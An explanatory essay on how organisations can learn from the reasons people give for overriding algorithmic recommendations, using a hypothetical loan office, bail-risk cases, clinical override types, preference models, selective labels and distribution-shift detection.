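# Learning from the reasons people give for overriding algorithmic recommendations

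## Overrides, stated reasons and the system that receives them

An algorithmic recommendation is an action that a computer system proposes for one case, such as granting a loan, releasing a defendant or ordering forty units of a product. In most high-stakes settings a person still makes the decision and may decide otherwise, and some organisations ask that person why. The answers are stored in court files, hospital records and bank databases, mostly so that a supervisor or an appeal court can check them. They could also help to correct the system, since a person who disagrees with it sometimes knows something that its builders missed, but they are used this way much less often. Research on doctors' overrides goes back two decades, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, but the resulting models and reviews were designed to suppress or audit overrides rather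 than learn from them.

A person who overrides an algorithm may be wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and concluded from experimental and field evidence that people mostly override for the worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, overrode recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates rose. But Green also cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who caught many of an algorithm's errors. Somebody therefore has to judge how much weight to give a reason for an override, which is most of the difficulty.

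### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a 12% chance that a borrower defaults. A recommendation is a proposed action. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a rule, and whoever writes the rule chooses which risks are acceptable. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows that the same scores can support very different recommendations. Court officers in Kentucky scored each arrested person on a checklist of up to 24 points and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk of reoffending or missing court was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation of no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing the scoring. About 90% of cases then came with a recommendation of leniency, although judges had previously been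 lenient in only 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14.

Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off, beyond the effect of anything judges learned from the risk level.

In New Jersey, one tool scores the defendant's risk, and a separate framework combines the score with the criminal charge to produce a recommendation. *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, also covered a second defendant, Hassan Travis, who had the lowest possible score, 1 out of 6, for both missing court and new crime. He was charged with first-degree robbery, so the framework still recommended against release. A judge who released Travis would have disagreed with the rule about robbery charges but not with the prediction.

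An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation the decision-maker saw. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, distinguishes two kinds. In a low-side override, the bank approves an applicant who doesn't meet the system's criteria. In a high-side override, it declines one who does.

A *stated reason* is the justification a decision-maker gives for an override. Albright reports that a Kentucky judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. New Jersey's statute, as printed in Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), is stricter and requires a court that goes against a risk-assessment recommendation to put an explanation in the document that authorises the release.

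### A loan office and its records

In a hypothetical small-town loan office, a model estimates each applicant's chance of default from the application form and credit file, and the software recommends approval when the estimate is below 8%. Officers make the decision. When they override the recommendation, the software prompts them for a reason, and three reasons are common.

Officers write "The town's main employer has closed" when they turn down applicants with clean records who worked at the plant. They write "She left work to care for her father" when they approve an applicant with a long gap in employment, although the model raises the estimated risk for any such gap. The third reason is "I know the family", with no further explanation.

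Each case leaves a record (x, r, a, j, y) with up to five parts: the model's inputs x, its recommendation r, the officer's action a, the stated reason j, and the outcome y, which here is whether the borrower repaid.

| Applicant | x (in part) | r | a | j | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant worker | steady wages, clean credit file | approve | decline | "The town's main employer has closed" | never known |
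| Carer | two-year gap in employment | decline | approve | "She left work to care for her father" | known in a few years |
| Family acquaintance | two missed payments | decline | approve | "I know the family" | known in a few years |

Most real records have no j, because the office asks for a reason only when an officer departs from the recommendation. The records therefore don't distinguish an officer who agreed in haste from one who agreed after an hour's thought. x is also incomplete. Officers meet applicants and live in the town, so they have *private information*, meaning facts about a case that the system does not have. They may include some of it in j, but the rest goes unrecorded.

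The outcome column has the most awkward gap, because if the officer declines a loan, there is no repayment to observe. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Selective labels* are outcomes that appear only for some decisions, and the decision-makers' own choices determine which. Their example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant comes back only if the judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same thing happens wherever an organisation screens people in or out.

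In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a problem he encountered as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, he could look up whether the borrower had defaulted. When it was more lenient, he couldn't, because the officers had not made the loan.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented office, and officers decline 100 whom the software recommended approving. If all 100 would have defaulted, the software made 100 more mistakes than the officers; if all 100 would have repaid, the officers made 100 more than the software. Counting the two kinds of mistake equally, the difference between their error rates could lie anywhere in a band 20 percentage points wide, and the other 900 cases don't narrow it. D'Amour gives a general formula from work by Ben-Michael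 and colleagues, in which the width of the band is the share of such cases multiplied by (1 + ℓ), where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to a bad one. In an office whose officers see the software's recommendations, these unresolvable cases are exactly the high-side overrides, including the plant worker's.

Retraining the model on the loans that the office made does not solve the problem. The office wants to know which of all its applicants will repay, but according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained this way estimates only who will repay among people whom officers already expected to repay.

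Let Y* be 1 if an applicant would default on a loan and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if the office grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. The file then holds only Y = ZY*, so a zero can mean either that a loan was repaid or that it was never made. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that two conditions must hold to get a single figure for an algorithm's performance from such a file. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to lend must be unrelated to whether they would have repaid. Every type of applicant must also have had some chance of a loan. The invented office can easily violate both conditions. Its officers turn down plant workers because of something that is not recorded, and if they had always refused people with long career gaps, there would be no repayment history for such people.

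### What the three reasons point to

The closed employer is a sign of *distribution shift*, which occurs when the cases a system meets, or the link between cases and outcomes, differ from those it was built on. The model's builders had years of data in which steady wages from the plant went with repayment. That link broke when the plant shut, and the credit files will take months to show it. Lenders know this problem well. According to the FDIC manual, scorecards could be regarded as antiquated on the day they enter service, because they take a long time to build and rest on long histories. A model built on data from years of growth may do badly in a recession, partly because people short of money may pay their secured debts first and their credit cards last.

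The carer's case involves no change in the world. Suppose that for many years the office's handbook told officers to treat any gap of more than a year as unemployment and to refuse the loan. The model's builders then had almost no repayment records for such applicants, so they counted the old refusals as bad loans. The handbook is now out of print, but the model's weights still encode its rule. This is a form of *status quo bias*, a tendency to favour existing practice or the default option more than its merits warrant. Waiting for more data will not correct the bias if officers follow the recommendations to decline, because the loans that could show the rule to be wrong are never made. Officers who override the recommendations gradually produce the missing evidence by making some of those loans.

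"I know the family" is harder to interpret because it could describe two different situations. The officer may have watched the applicant's parents pay off three loans through a bad decade, which would be valuable private information. Or the officer may be doing a favour for friends, which would put applicants whom no officer knows at a disadvantage.

Bank examiners sort overrides in a similar way. The FDIC distinguishes *informational* overrides, where management learns something that the score leaves out, from *policy* overrides, where management has set a special rule for a type of application, and *intuitional* overrides, which rest on judgment instead of the model. The plant closure override is informational. The family acquaintance override looks intuitional, unless the officer can be persuaded to say what he knows. The carer's case is harder to classify. The fact about her father is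 information, but if management agreed with the officers and wrote a rule for carers, the next such approval would be a policy override. These categories describe the source of an override but don't establish whether the model needs changing.

### Explaining and justifying

Explaining a decision means saying what caused it, while justifying it means saying what supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, or what philosophers call a normative reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. That is her motivating reason, the one she acts on. If she told parliament she was acting to reduce obesity, she would be giving a good justification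 but a false explanation. Some causes are neither kind of reason. For example, a loan officer may approve more loans late in the day because of tiredness, without treating tiredness as a reason to lend.

A stated reason justifies an override but may not explain what caused it. Sometimes the reason is stated only after the decision. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without giving a written explanation. The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for a written explanation more than seven weeks after an appeal court had ruled on the decision. An override may also have causes that nobody would write down. Albright's results fit the theory that judges follow recommendations partly because doing so shields them from blame if things go wrong, and she cites anecdotes of officials who attracted more blame for departing from one. Someone who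 expects that scrutiny has a motive to choose the reason that will look best.

If an officer says the plant has closed, the office can check, whatever the officer's motive for mentioning it. Motive matters much more when the reason contains nothing to check, as with "I know the family", or when someone wants to count similar reasons as independent reports.

Courts already assess reasons on their merits in this way. Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and, separately, over drugs, and the trial judge released him against the recommendation in both cases, partly because the tool had wrongly treated the shooting as a "pending charge" when it scored the drug case. The Supreme Court agreed that this was a mistake in the inputs. But it held that the judge should not have treated two earlier drug convictions as one without knowing more, and that he was wrong to discount the evidence over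 an informant's reliability. It also faulted him for apparently giving little weight to nine missed court dates. The judge had given several reasons for a single override, at least one of them sound, and the court sent the case back because it could not tell how far the errors had affected the ruling.

A person's stated reason also differs from an "explanation", which in AI research now usually means an account of its own output that a system gives its user, such as a note that two missed payments raised an applicant's risk estimate. A stated reason goes from the person to the system. Green reports studies in which these system explanations failed to help people use predictions well and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations more. The explanations can still affect the reasons people give. For example, an officer who reads that a career gap counted against an applicant can object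 to that specifically.

### From a reason to a better system

An office that wants to learn from its officers' reasons has three design problems to solve.

*Eliciting* reasons means getting people to say something true and specific without wearing them out. Kentucky's procedure was quick, but Albright's data on about 131,000 cases do not show what judges and court officers discussed. Green notes that some agencies go to the other extreme and require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override.

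*Representing* reasons means putting them into a form the system can use. Banks often attach a code to each loan made as an exception so they can compare how those loans perform with the rest, and the FDIC tells its examiners to check whether staff later drop or change the codes in ways that spoil the comparison. A code for "local knowledge" would not distinguish the closed plant from the family friendship. Designers can also write the reason into the system as an exception to a rule, as some builders of early expert systems did, or use it in training a model.

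*Acting* on reasons means deciding which of them should change the system and how widely each change should apply. The plant closure might call for a temporary limit on lending in one town. The carer's case might call for reviewing how the model treats every applicant with a gap. "I know the family" might call only for a follow-up question to the officer.

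## What a stated reason adds to an override

An override by itself doesn't show why somebody made it, and the right change to the system usually depends on the cause.

### Why a bare override is ambiguous

Suppose the loan office's software recommends approving a loan secured on farm machinery, and the officer declines it. She may have private information, for example that the applicant's biggest customer has just gone bankrupt. She may have only the facts in the file and think the software gives too little weight to existing debts. She may have no time that week to arrange a valuation of the machinery. Her branch may have a rule against lending on machinery. Or she may never have handled a loan of this kind and decline it to avoid making a mistake. The office's record would look the same in all five cases.

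In practice, people override algorithms for mixed reasons. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* studied packing workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who departed from an algorithm's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had more information than the algorithm and found better solutions, while others disliked the instructions or couldn't follow them precisely. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), which reviews research on why people only partly follow recommendations, describes warehouse workers who fitted orders into smaller boxes than recommended because the algorithm didn't account for which items fold or squash. The review also covers people who weigh competing objectives differently from the algorithm, and people who may overrate human performance.

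Each cause calls for a different change. If the officer knew about the bankruptcy, the office should find a way to record facts about an applicant's customers. If she disagreed about the debts, it should review the model's weights. A lack of time calls for more staff or quicker valuations, a branch rule should be added to the software as a rule, and an inexperienced officer needs training. If the office instead retrained the model by counting every such refusal as a bad loan, the model would become stricter with farmers in general, even though only one of the five officers disagreed with how it weighed the file.

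A system can sometimes do well without knowing why people override it. At Alibaba, a new algorithm predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed its instructions in advance. In a randomised field experiment, this cut switching on the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time by 4.5%. A slightly larger box does little harm, but a hospital that adapted to its doctors' overrides in the same way could withdraw a good treatment because many doctors were nervous about prescribing it.

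Collecting more overrides does not by itself separate the causes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. An officer who always refuses farm loans might want to avoid them and act accordingly, or she might want to make them and always do the opposite. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost no complexity.

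Any manager would reject the second story about the officer, but only by relying on an assumption about loan officers that didn't come from the refusals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some such assumption always has to come from outside the observed behaviour. More ordinary versions of the problem are harder to dismiss. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors who see patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The doctors differ in skill, meaning how little noise there is in their reading of the patient, and in the payoffs they attach to the possible results. Two doctors who treat the same patient differently may have read her tests differently, or they may disagree about how bad it is to treat someone who isn't ill.

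The theorem also applies to stated reasons. Writing a reason is a form of behaviour, and an office can learn from it only by assuming that people mostly mean what they write. But that assumption is more familiar than a guess about how inexperience affects a pattern of refusals, and an office can test it by checking some of the reasons.

### Five types of override

*Learning from Disagreement*, by Prabhjot Singh and colleagues, builds a framework for clinical AI around these distinctions. In its main example, a system recommends that a primary care clinician start a 67-year-old patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced internist accepts after checking the patient's kidney function and potassium. A nurse practitioner two years out of training has never started the drug on his own, so he refers the patient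 to a cardiologist. Another early-career clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of what the system recommends. Counting these responses would give two for the drug and one against, but only the internist's is much evidence of whether the drug is right for this patient.

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by the source of the discrepancy, and each type calls for updating something different.

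| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | What to update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The system's description of the patient | The patient admits to not taking her medication |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model, which estimates how good each action is | An internist rejects the drug because potassium is 5.6 |
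| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Neither model; leave the case out of the preference data | No time to counsel the patient at this visit |
| Protocol | Follows an institutional rule that takes precedence | The system's description of the organisation | The clinic requires a cardiologist's sign-off |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the action | The capability model, which estimates each clinician's skill | The nurse practitioner has never started the drug |

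Whether an override belongs under context or judgment depends on what data the system has, as well as on the clinician's reasoning. If the system has the potassium reading, the override belongs under judgment, because the internist disagrees about what the reading implies. If the laboratory phoned the result through and nobody entered it, the same override for the same reason belongs under context, and the remedy is better data entry. Workflow overrides are still useful after the designers drop them from training, because a high rate of them shows that staff can't realistically do what the system recommends.

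### The preference model

To learn from overrides, Singh and colleagues adapt the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for working out how good things are from people's choices between pairs of them. Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from people's choices between two answers. In the clinical version, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation is

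P(a′ ≻ r | s, c, κ) = σ( β(κ) · [R\*(s, a′, c) − R\*(s, r, c)] )

where

- r is the recommended action and a′ is what the clinician does instead;
- s is the patient's state as the system records it, which corresponds to x in the loan office's files;
- c is the organisational context, above all how the organisation gets paid;
- κ is the clinician's capability, a number from 0 to 1 that applies to one clinical area and can change over time;
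- R\* is the true value of an action for that patient in that context;
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability;
- β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, with β₀ and β₁ both positive, sets how closely choices follow true value.

Suppose β₀ is 1, β₁ is 5, and the recommended drug is better than a referral by 0.5 on the reward scale. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 has a β of 5.5 and would override about 6% of the time. One with a capability of 0.2 has a β of 2 and would override about 27% of the time. An override by the more capable clinician is therefore stronger evidence against the drug.

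Putting c inside the reward deliberately departs from earlier work on clinical treatment. Under fee-for-service payment, a referral generates more billable visits, whereas a contract that pays for results rewards starting the drug promptly. An organisation that adopts this formula must decide whether its system should learn what is best for the patient or what is best under the contract, which are the same only if the contract is a good one.

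A clinician can also modify a recommendation instead of rejecting it, for example by prescribing a lower dose. Singh and colleagues consider this the most informative response because it shows that the recommendation was nearly right and which way to adjust it.

### Suppression bias and joint training

*Learning from Disagreement* gives a hypothetical case in which 35 of 50 primary care physicians override the recommendation to start the drug because they doubt their own skill. A system that gives every physician equal weight would learn from the majority that referral is better and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues use the term *suppression bias* for the loss of correct recommendations because people who could not carry them out kept overriding them. They expect it to do the most damage with complex treatments that guidelines recommend but many clinicians hesitate to start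 without support, which is also where a good system could help most.

Their remedy is to train two models together. The reward model estimates how good each action is, and the capability model estimates how skilled each clinician is in each area. Training alternates between them:

1. Hold the reward model fixed, and rate each clinician by how well it predicts that clinician's responses. Good predictions mean high capability.
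2. Hold the capability ratings fixed, and refit the reward model with each response weighted by β(κ).
3. Repeat, since a new reward model changes the ratings and new ratings change the weights.

This prevents suppression bias among the 50 physicians only if the designer gives capability enough weight. Suppose the 35 who override have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have 0.9, and treat the refitting as a weighted vote. If β₀ and β₁ are both 1, the overrides have a total weight of 42 and the acceptances 28.5, so the system still drops the drug. If β₁ is 5 instead, the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 82.5 to 70, and the system keeps the drug.

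The preference equation also fits the example badly. Because β is always positive, even the least capable clinician has less than a 50% chance of choosing the worse action. With the numbers above, only about 9 of the 35 less skilled physicians would override, and no positive values of β₀ and β₁ would make most of them likely to. The equation treats low skill as random error, but a nurse practitioner who refers every such patient makes the same choice each time for the same reason. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, inference that assumes random error goes wrong when people repeat a poor choice. Adding a term for an action's difficulty, larger for less skilled clinicians, would probably describe these physicians better.

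A more serious problem is that the procedure rates clinicians by their agreement with the current reward model. Suppose the loan office used it in the month after the plant closed. The model could not predict the decisions of the first officers to turn down plant workers, so their capability ratings would fall and their overrides would count for less, even though they were right.

Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity. They propose checking the finished reward model against patient outcomes it wasn't trained on, and starting again if the actions it scores highest are associated with worse outcomes. They say this check needs careful causal analysis, because a patient admitted to hospital after a referral might have been admitted anyway. Experienced clinicians can also share a bad habit, and giving their responses extra weight would reinforce it. Singh and colleagues call this problem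 *amplification bias* and say their method doesn't prevent it.

Some separate evidence suggests that expert preference is an unreliable guide to quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared AI models using experts' ratings of their answers to clinical questions. Models with higher Bradley–Terry preference scores did not reliably receive higher ratings for accuracy or harmlessness, and raters agreed less about accuracy than about broader aspects of behaviour. Because the experts were rating AI answers, the result applies only loosely to treatment decisions.

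No published results yet show how well the framework works. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, a company that deploys such a system, and developed the framework during a single deployment. They say validation is under way and they will report it separately.

### Inferring the type or asking for it

Most clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so *Learning from Disagreement* proposes a classifier that infers the type from four kinds of evidence. The first is what the clinician did instead. A changed dose suggests context or judgment, and a completely different pathway suggests protocol or capability. The second is the clinician's past overrides, and the third is what more capable colleagues do with the same recommendation. The fourth is the clinician's stated reason, such as "not comfortable initiating", where the software collects one. Singh and colleagues call such reasons direct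 but noisy labels and would use them to get the classifier started.

An override pattern alone can have several explanations. In another illustration from Singh and colleagues, experienced internists override the heart drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. Singh and colleagues attribute the higher rates to a lack of skill. Junior staff could also be seeing patients with more complications, or senior staff could have stopped checking the recommendations. A reason such as "never started this drug before" would support the first explanation.

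Bayes' rule shows how much a reason can help. Suppose a loan officer overrides for one of three causes: the model is wrong about the case (prior probability 0.3), the officer is acting from habit (0.5), or there is a practical constraint (0.2). The officer gives a specific reason, such as "her biggest customer went bankrupt in May". Suppose also that officers give reasons of that kind in 40% of the overrides where the model is wrong and in 5% of the others. The posterior probability of each cause is its prior times the probability of such a reason given that cause, divided by the sum of these products, which is 0.155. The probability that the model is wrong therefore rises from 0.3 to about 0.77.

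| Cause | Prior | Chance of a reason like this | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.77 |
| Habit | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Practical constraint | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

The probability that the model is wrong rises from 0.3 to about 0.77. If the officer writes "professional judgement", which officers are equally likely to write whatever the cause, the probability stays at 0.3. This is true whether they write it in 5% or 90% of overrides, because only the ratios between the chances matter. A reason can also make it less likely that the model is wrong. If officers write "no time for a valuation" in 60% of overrides with a practical constraint, 10% of those from habit and 2% of those where the model is wrong, that reason raises the probability of a constraint to 0.68 and lowers the probability that the model is wrong to 0.03.

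The weak point is the column of chances, which are invented here. Estimating them requires investigating what really happened in a sample of overrides, and the chances may change once people learn which reasons go unquestioned. If officers acting from habit gave specific-sounding reasons 30% of the time instead of 5%, the 0.77 would fall to 0.43.

In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) studied medication alerts that staff overrode in the intensive care units of an American academic hospital. Staff could give no explanation for an override or choose one of six coded reasons, including "Inaccurate warning", which they chose for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked the patients' charts for the 93 of these that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions, and judged 61 of the overrides (66%) appropriate.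 These were 40 of the 48 overrides of allergy alerts and 21 of the 30 overrides of dose alerts. They judged none of the 15 overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, because all of those warnings were accurate.

The value of a reason therefore depends on the kind of recommendation it concerns, and an office or hospital would need a separate estimate for each kind. Overrides coded "Inaccurate warning" also don't appear to have been appropriate more often than overrides in general. HealthLeaders reports on a study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, in which 81.6% of 2,448 overrides were appropriate, regardless of the reason staff gave. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different mixes of alerts.

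The reviewers learned more from the charts than from the code. Among the allergy alerts, they found 30 cases where the patient had tolerated the drug before and 5 where the software had matched the wrong ingredient. In one of those 5, someone had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. A hospital can fix that error, but staff who chose a code could not add a comment, so the reviewers had to find the details themselves. Any method that only assigns a type has the same limitation. If an override is classified under "context", engineers know that the system lacks some fact about the patient, but they still have to find out which one.

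Many recorded reasons are even less informative. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9%. Both describe what the clinician plans to do next and are compatible with a good alert. "Patient has already tolerated combination", chosen for 15.7%, at least offers a fact that the software may not have. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found these same reasons among the most common for interaction alerts. These reasons would change the probabilities in the Bayes example only a little.

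### The size of an override

If people depart further from a recommendation when they know more, an organisation could skip the reasons and measure how far they depart. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested a hypothesis that would undermine this shortcut, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They proposed that people tend towards *naive advice weighting*: they average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they know anything it doesn't. As a formula, with w as the constant weight,

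final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction.

Suppose a shop manager gives equal weight to an algorithm's prediction and her own. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas. The manager knows that a festival will add 40, so she predicts 140 and settles on 120. The algorithm also predicts sales of 100 raincoats. She has no extra information about raincoats but misreads last year's figures, predicts 70 and settles on 85. The two adjustments, 20 and 15, are almost the same size, but the first should have been 40 and the second zero.

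Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. As expected, participants tended to average the algorithm's predictions with their own, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though its workings stayed hidden. A third experiment cut error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

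*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion. In its mathematical models, asking people only for the adjustment that their private information justifies leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because people make random errors when they process data the algorithm already has. The advantage shrinks if they also make random errors in judging their private information, and it disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. Asked for an adjustment, the shop manager would answer 40 for umbrellas and zero for raincoats, and if she gave "festival" as her reason, the shop could check the date.

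People can also combine evidence badly in ways other than giving it a constant weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who combine private information and AI recommendations imperfectly, and singles out correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. An officer who reads the same credit file as the software may take its agreement as confirmation, even though it adds almost no information. How far she moves from the software's estimate would then be a poor measure of what she knows. In many settings the decision is binary, such as whether to release a defendant, so there is no distance to measure.

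Researchers can instead use outcomes to test statistically for private information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a test that pairs cases with nearly identical recorded inputs and swaps the expert's predictions within each pair. If the expert used only the recorded inputs, the swaps should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If the original predictions fit the outcomes better, the expert knew something else. In a simulated example, the test detected private information even though the expert's predictions were much less accurate overall than the algorithm's. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines whether advisers in a working college advising programme use information that the algorithm lacks.

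This approach doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or patience. But it requires data on outcomes, and the loan office has none for applicants it turned down. It also shows only that the expert knows something. An office that ran the test on its approvals might learn that its officers have useful private information about carers, but it would still have to ask them what that information was.

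## Stated reasons as evidence of distribution shift

An officer's note that the plant has closed explains one refusal, but if several officers start giving that reason in the same month, the office should suspect that the model's data no longer describe the town. The office could also learn this by waiting for loans to default or by monitoring applications for changes. Stated reasons are useful here only if they arrive sooner than those signals or contain information that those signals don't.

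### What can change, and who would notice

A model learns from pairs of inputs X and outcomes Y. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for finding shifts in medical data, defines three kinds of shift according to which part of the pattern changes:

- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but cases with the same inputs still turn out the same way, so P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic's patients might become older on average.
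- In *label shift*, the overall rate of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but cases with a given outcome look as they did before, so P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease might become more common in winter and cause the same symptoms.
- In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. A new treatment might change how a disease progresses.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift in a model's inputs as a change in the population. If recorded missed payments fall by half, borrowers may have become more reliable, or the credit bureau may have stopped sending some of its records. The office has to know which happened, because retraining the model on faulty records would build the fault into it.

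| Change | Example in the loan office | What an officer might say | What officers would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A delivery firm moves in, and many applicants are now self-employed drivers | "The form doesn't suit drivers' income" | The average age of applicants rising by a few months a year |
| Label shift | A rival lender shuts, and more people who will default apply, though they look just like earlier defaulters | "We're getting the other place's customers" | Defaults rising from 5% to 6% |
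| Concept shift | The plant closes, and steady wages there no longer predict repayment | "The town's main employer has closed" | Borrowers nationally starting to pay phone bills before loans |
| Data fault | The credit bureau's feed starts to report missed payments as zero | "He told me about two missed payments, but the file shows none" | A wrong value in an input that officers can't see |

Loan officers notice events and oddities in single cases but are poor at noticing small changes in rates. If the default rate rose from 5% to 6%, an officer who makes 50 loans a month would see an average of 3 defaults from each month's loans instead of 2.5.

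Also, officers can object only to what the software shows them. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that it is particularly hard to detect when hospital software fails to show an alert it should have shown. A doctor can't override an alert that never appeared. The equivalent in the loan office is a wrong recommendation that officers accept without comment.

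Reasons can add the most under concept shift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, introduced artificial shifts into a fraud-detection dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty caught every covariate shift and mixed shift, but never caught a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. Better statistics would not have helped, because the inputs looked the same before and after the shift, but an officer who knows that the plant has closed has information that the inputs lack.

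Solozobov also lists the frequency of overrides among the signals an organisation could monitor, and rates it as moderately useful for detecting concept shift, although he didn't test it. He warns that it lags the shift by days or weeks and can't distinguish a failing model from a new policy, a seasonal pattern or a change of staff. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for systems that combine people, AI and automatic controllers, makes a similar criticism of standard drift detectors, which can show that something has drifted but not where the problem started. The reasons people give could supply some of this missing information, since an officer who refuses a loan because of a new lending policy will probably say so.

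### The plant closure in numbers

Suppose the software recommends approving 500 applications a month, and 5% of these applicants would normally default. The plant then closes, which raises the default rate for 20 of the 500 from 5% to 40%. The office finds out after 12 months whether each borrower has defaulted.

If officers grant all 500 loans, the office can expect 480 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.40 = 32 defaults from a month's loans instead of 25, which raises the default rate from 5% to 6.4%. But the monthly rate varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 1 percentage point, so a rise of 1.4 points in one month wouldn't be surprising. The office would need two months of loans for the rise to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. By then, 14 months would have passed since the closure.

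Now suppose that officers recognise 10 of the 20 affected applicants each month, refuse them, and choose the reason code "local employer closed". Officers used this code about 0.2 times a month before the closure and now use it 10 times a month. At the old rate, if uses were independent, three or more would occur in about one month in 870. At the new rate, the third use comes after about nine days on average.

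The same refusals make the shift harder to see in the outcomes. The office now makes 490 loans a month, of which 480 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40 = 28 end in default, so the observed default rate is 5.7%. If officers recognised and refused all 20, the observed rate would be 5%, the same as before the plant closed.

| Affected applicants refused each month | Loans made | Expected defaults | Observed default rate | Months from closure until the rise reaches two standard errors |
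|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 32 | 6.4% | 14 |
| 10 | 490 | 28 | 5.7% | 20 |
| All 20 | 480 | 24 | 5.0% | Never |

This results from selective labels. The better the officers' overrides are, the better the model looks, so an office that judged the model by its repayment figures could conclude that nothing was wrong and tell officers to override less.

Medicine has a closely related problem. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient stays uninfected and the prediction looks like a mistake, so estimates of the model's performance become more biased as it helps prevent more infections. One remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but that may deprive them of treatment. The loan office could similarly grant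 a few of the refused loans at random, but plant workers would default on 40% of theirs.

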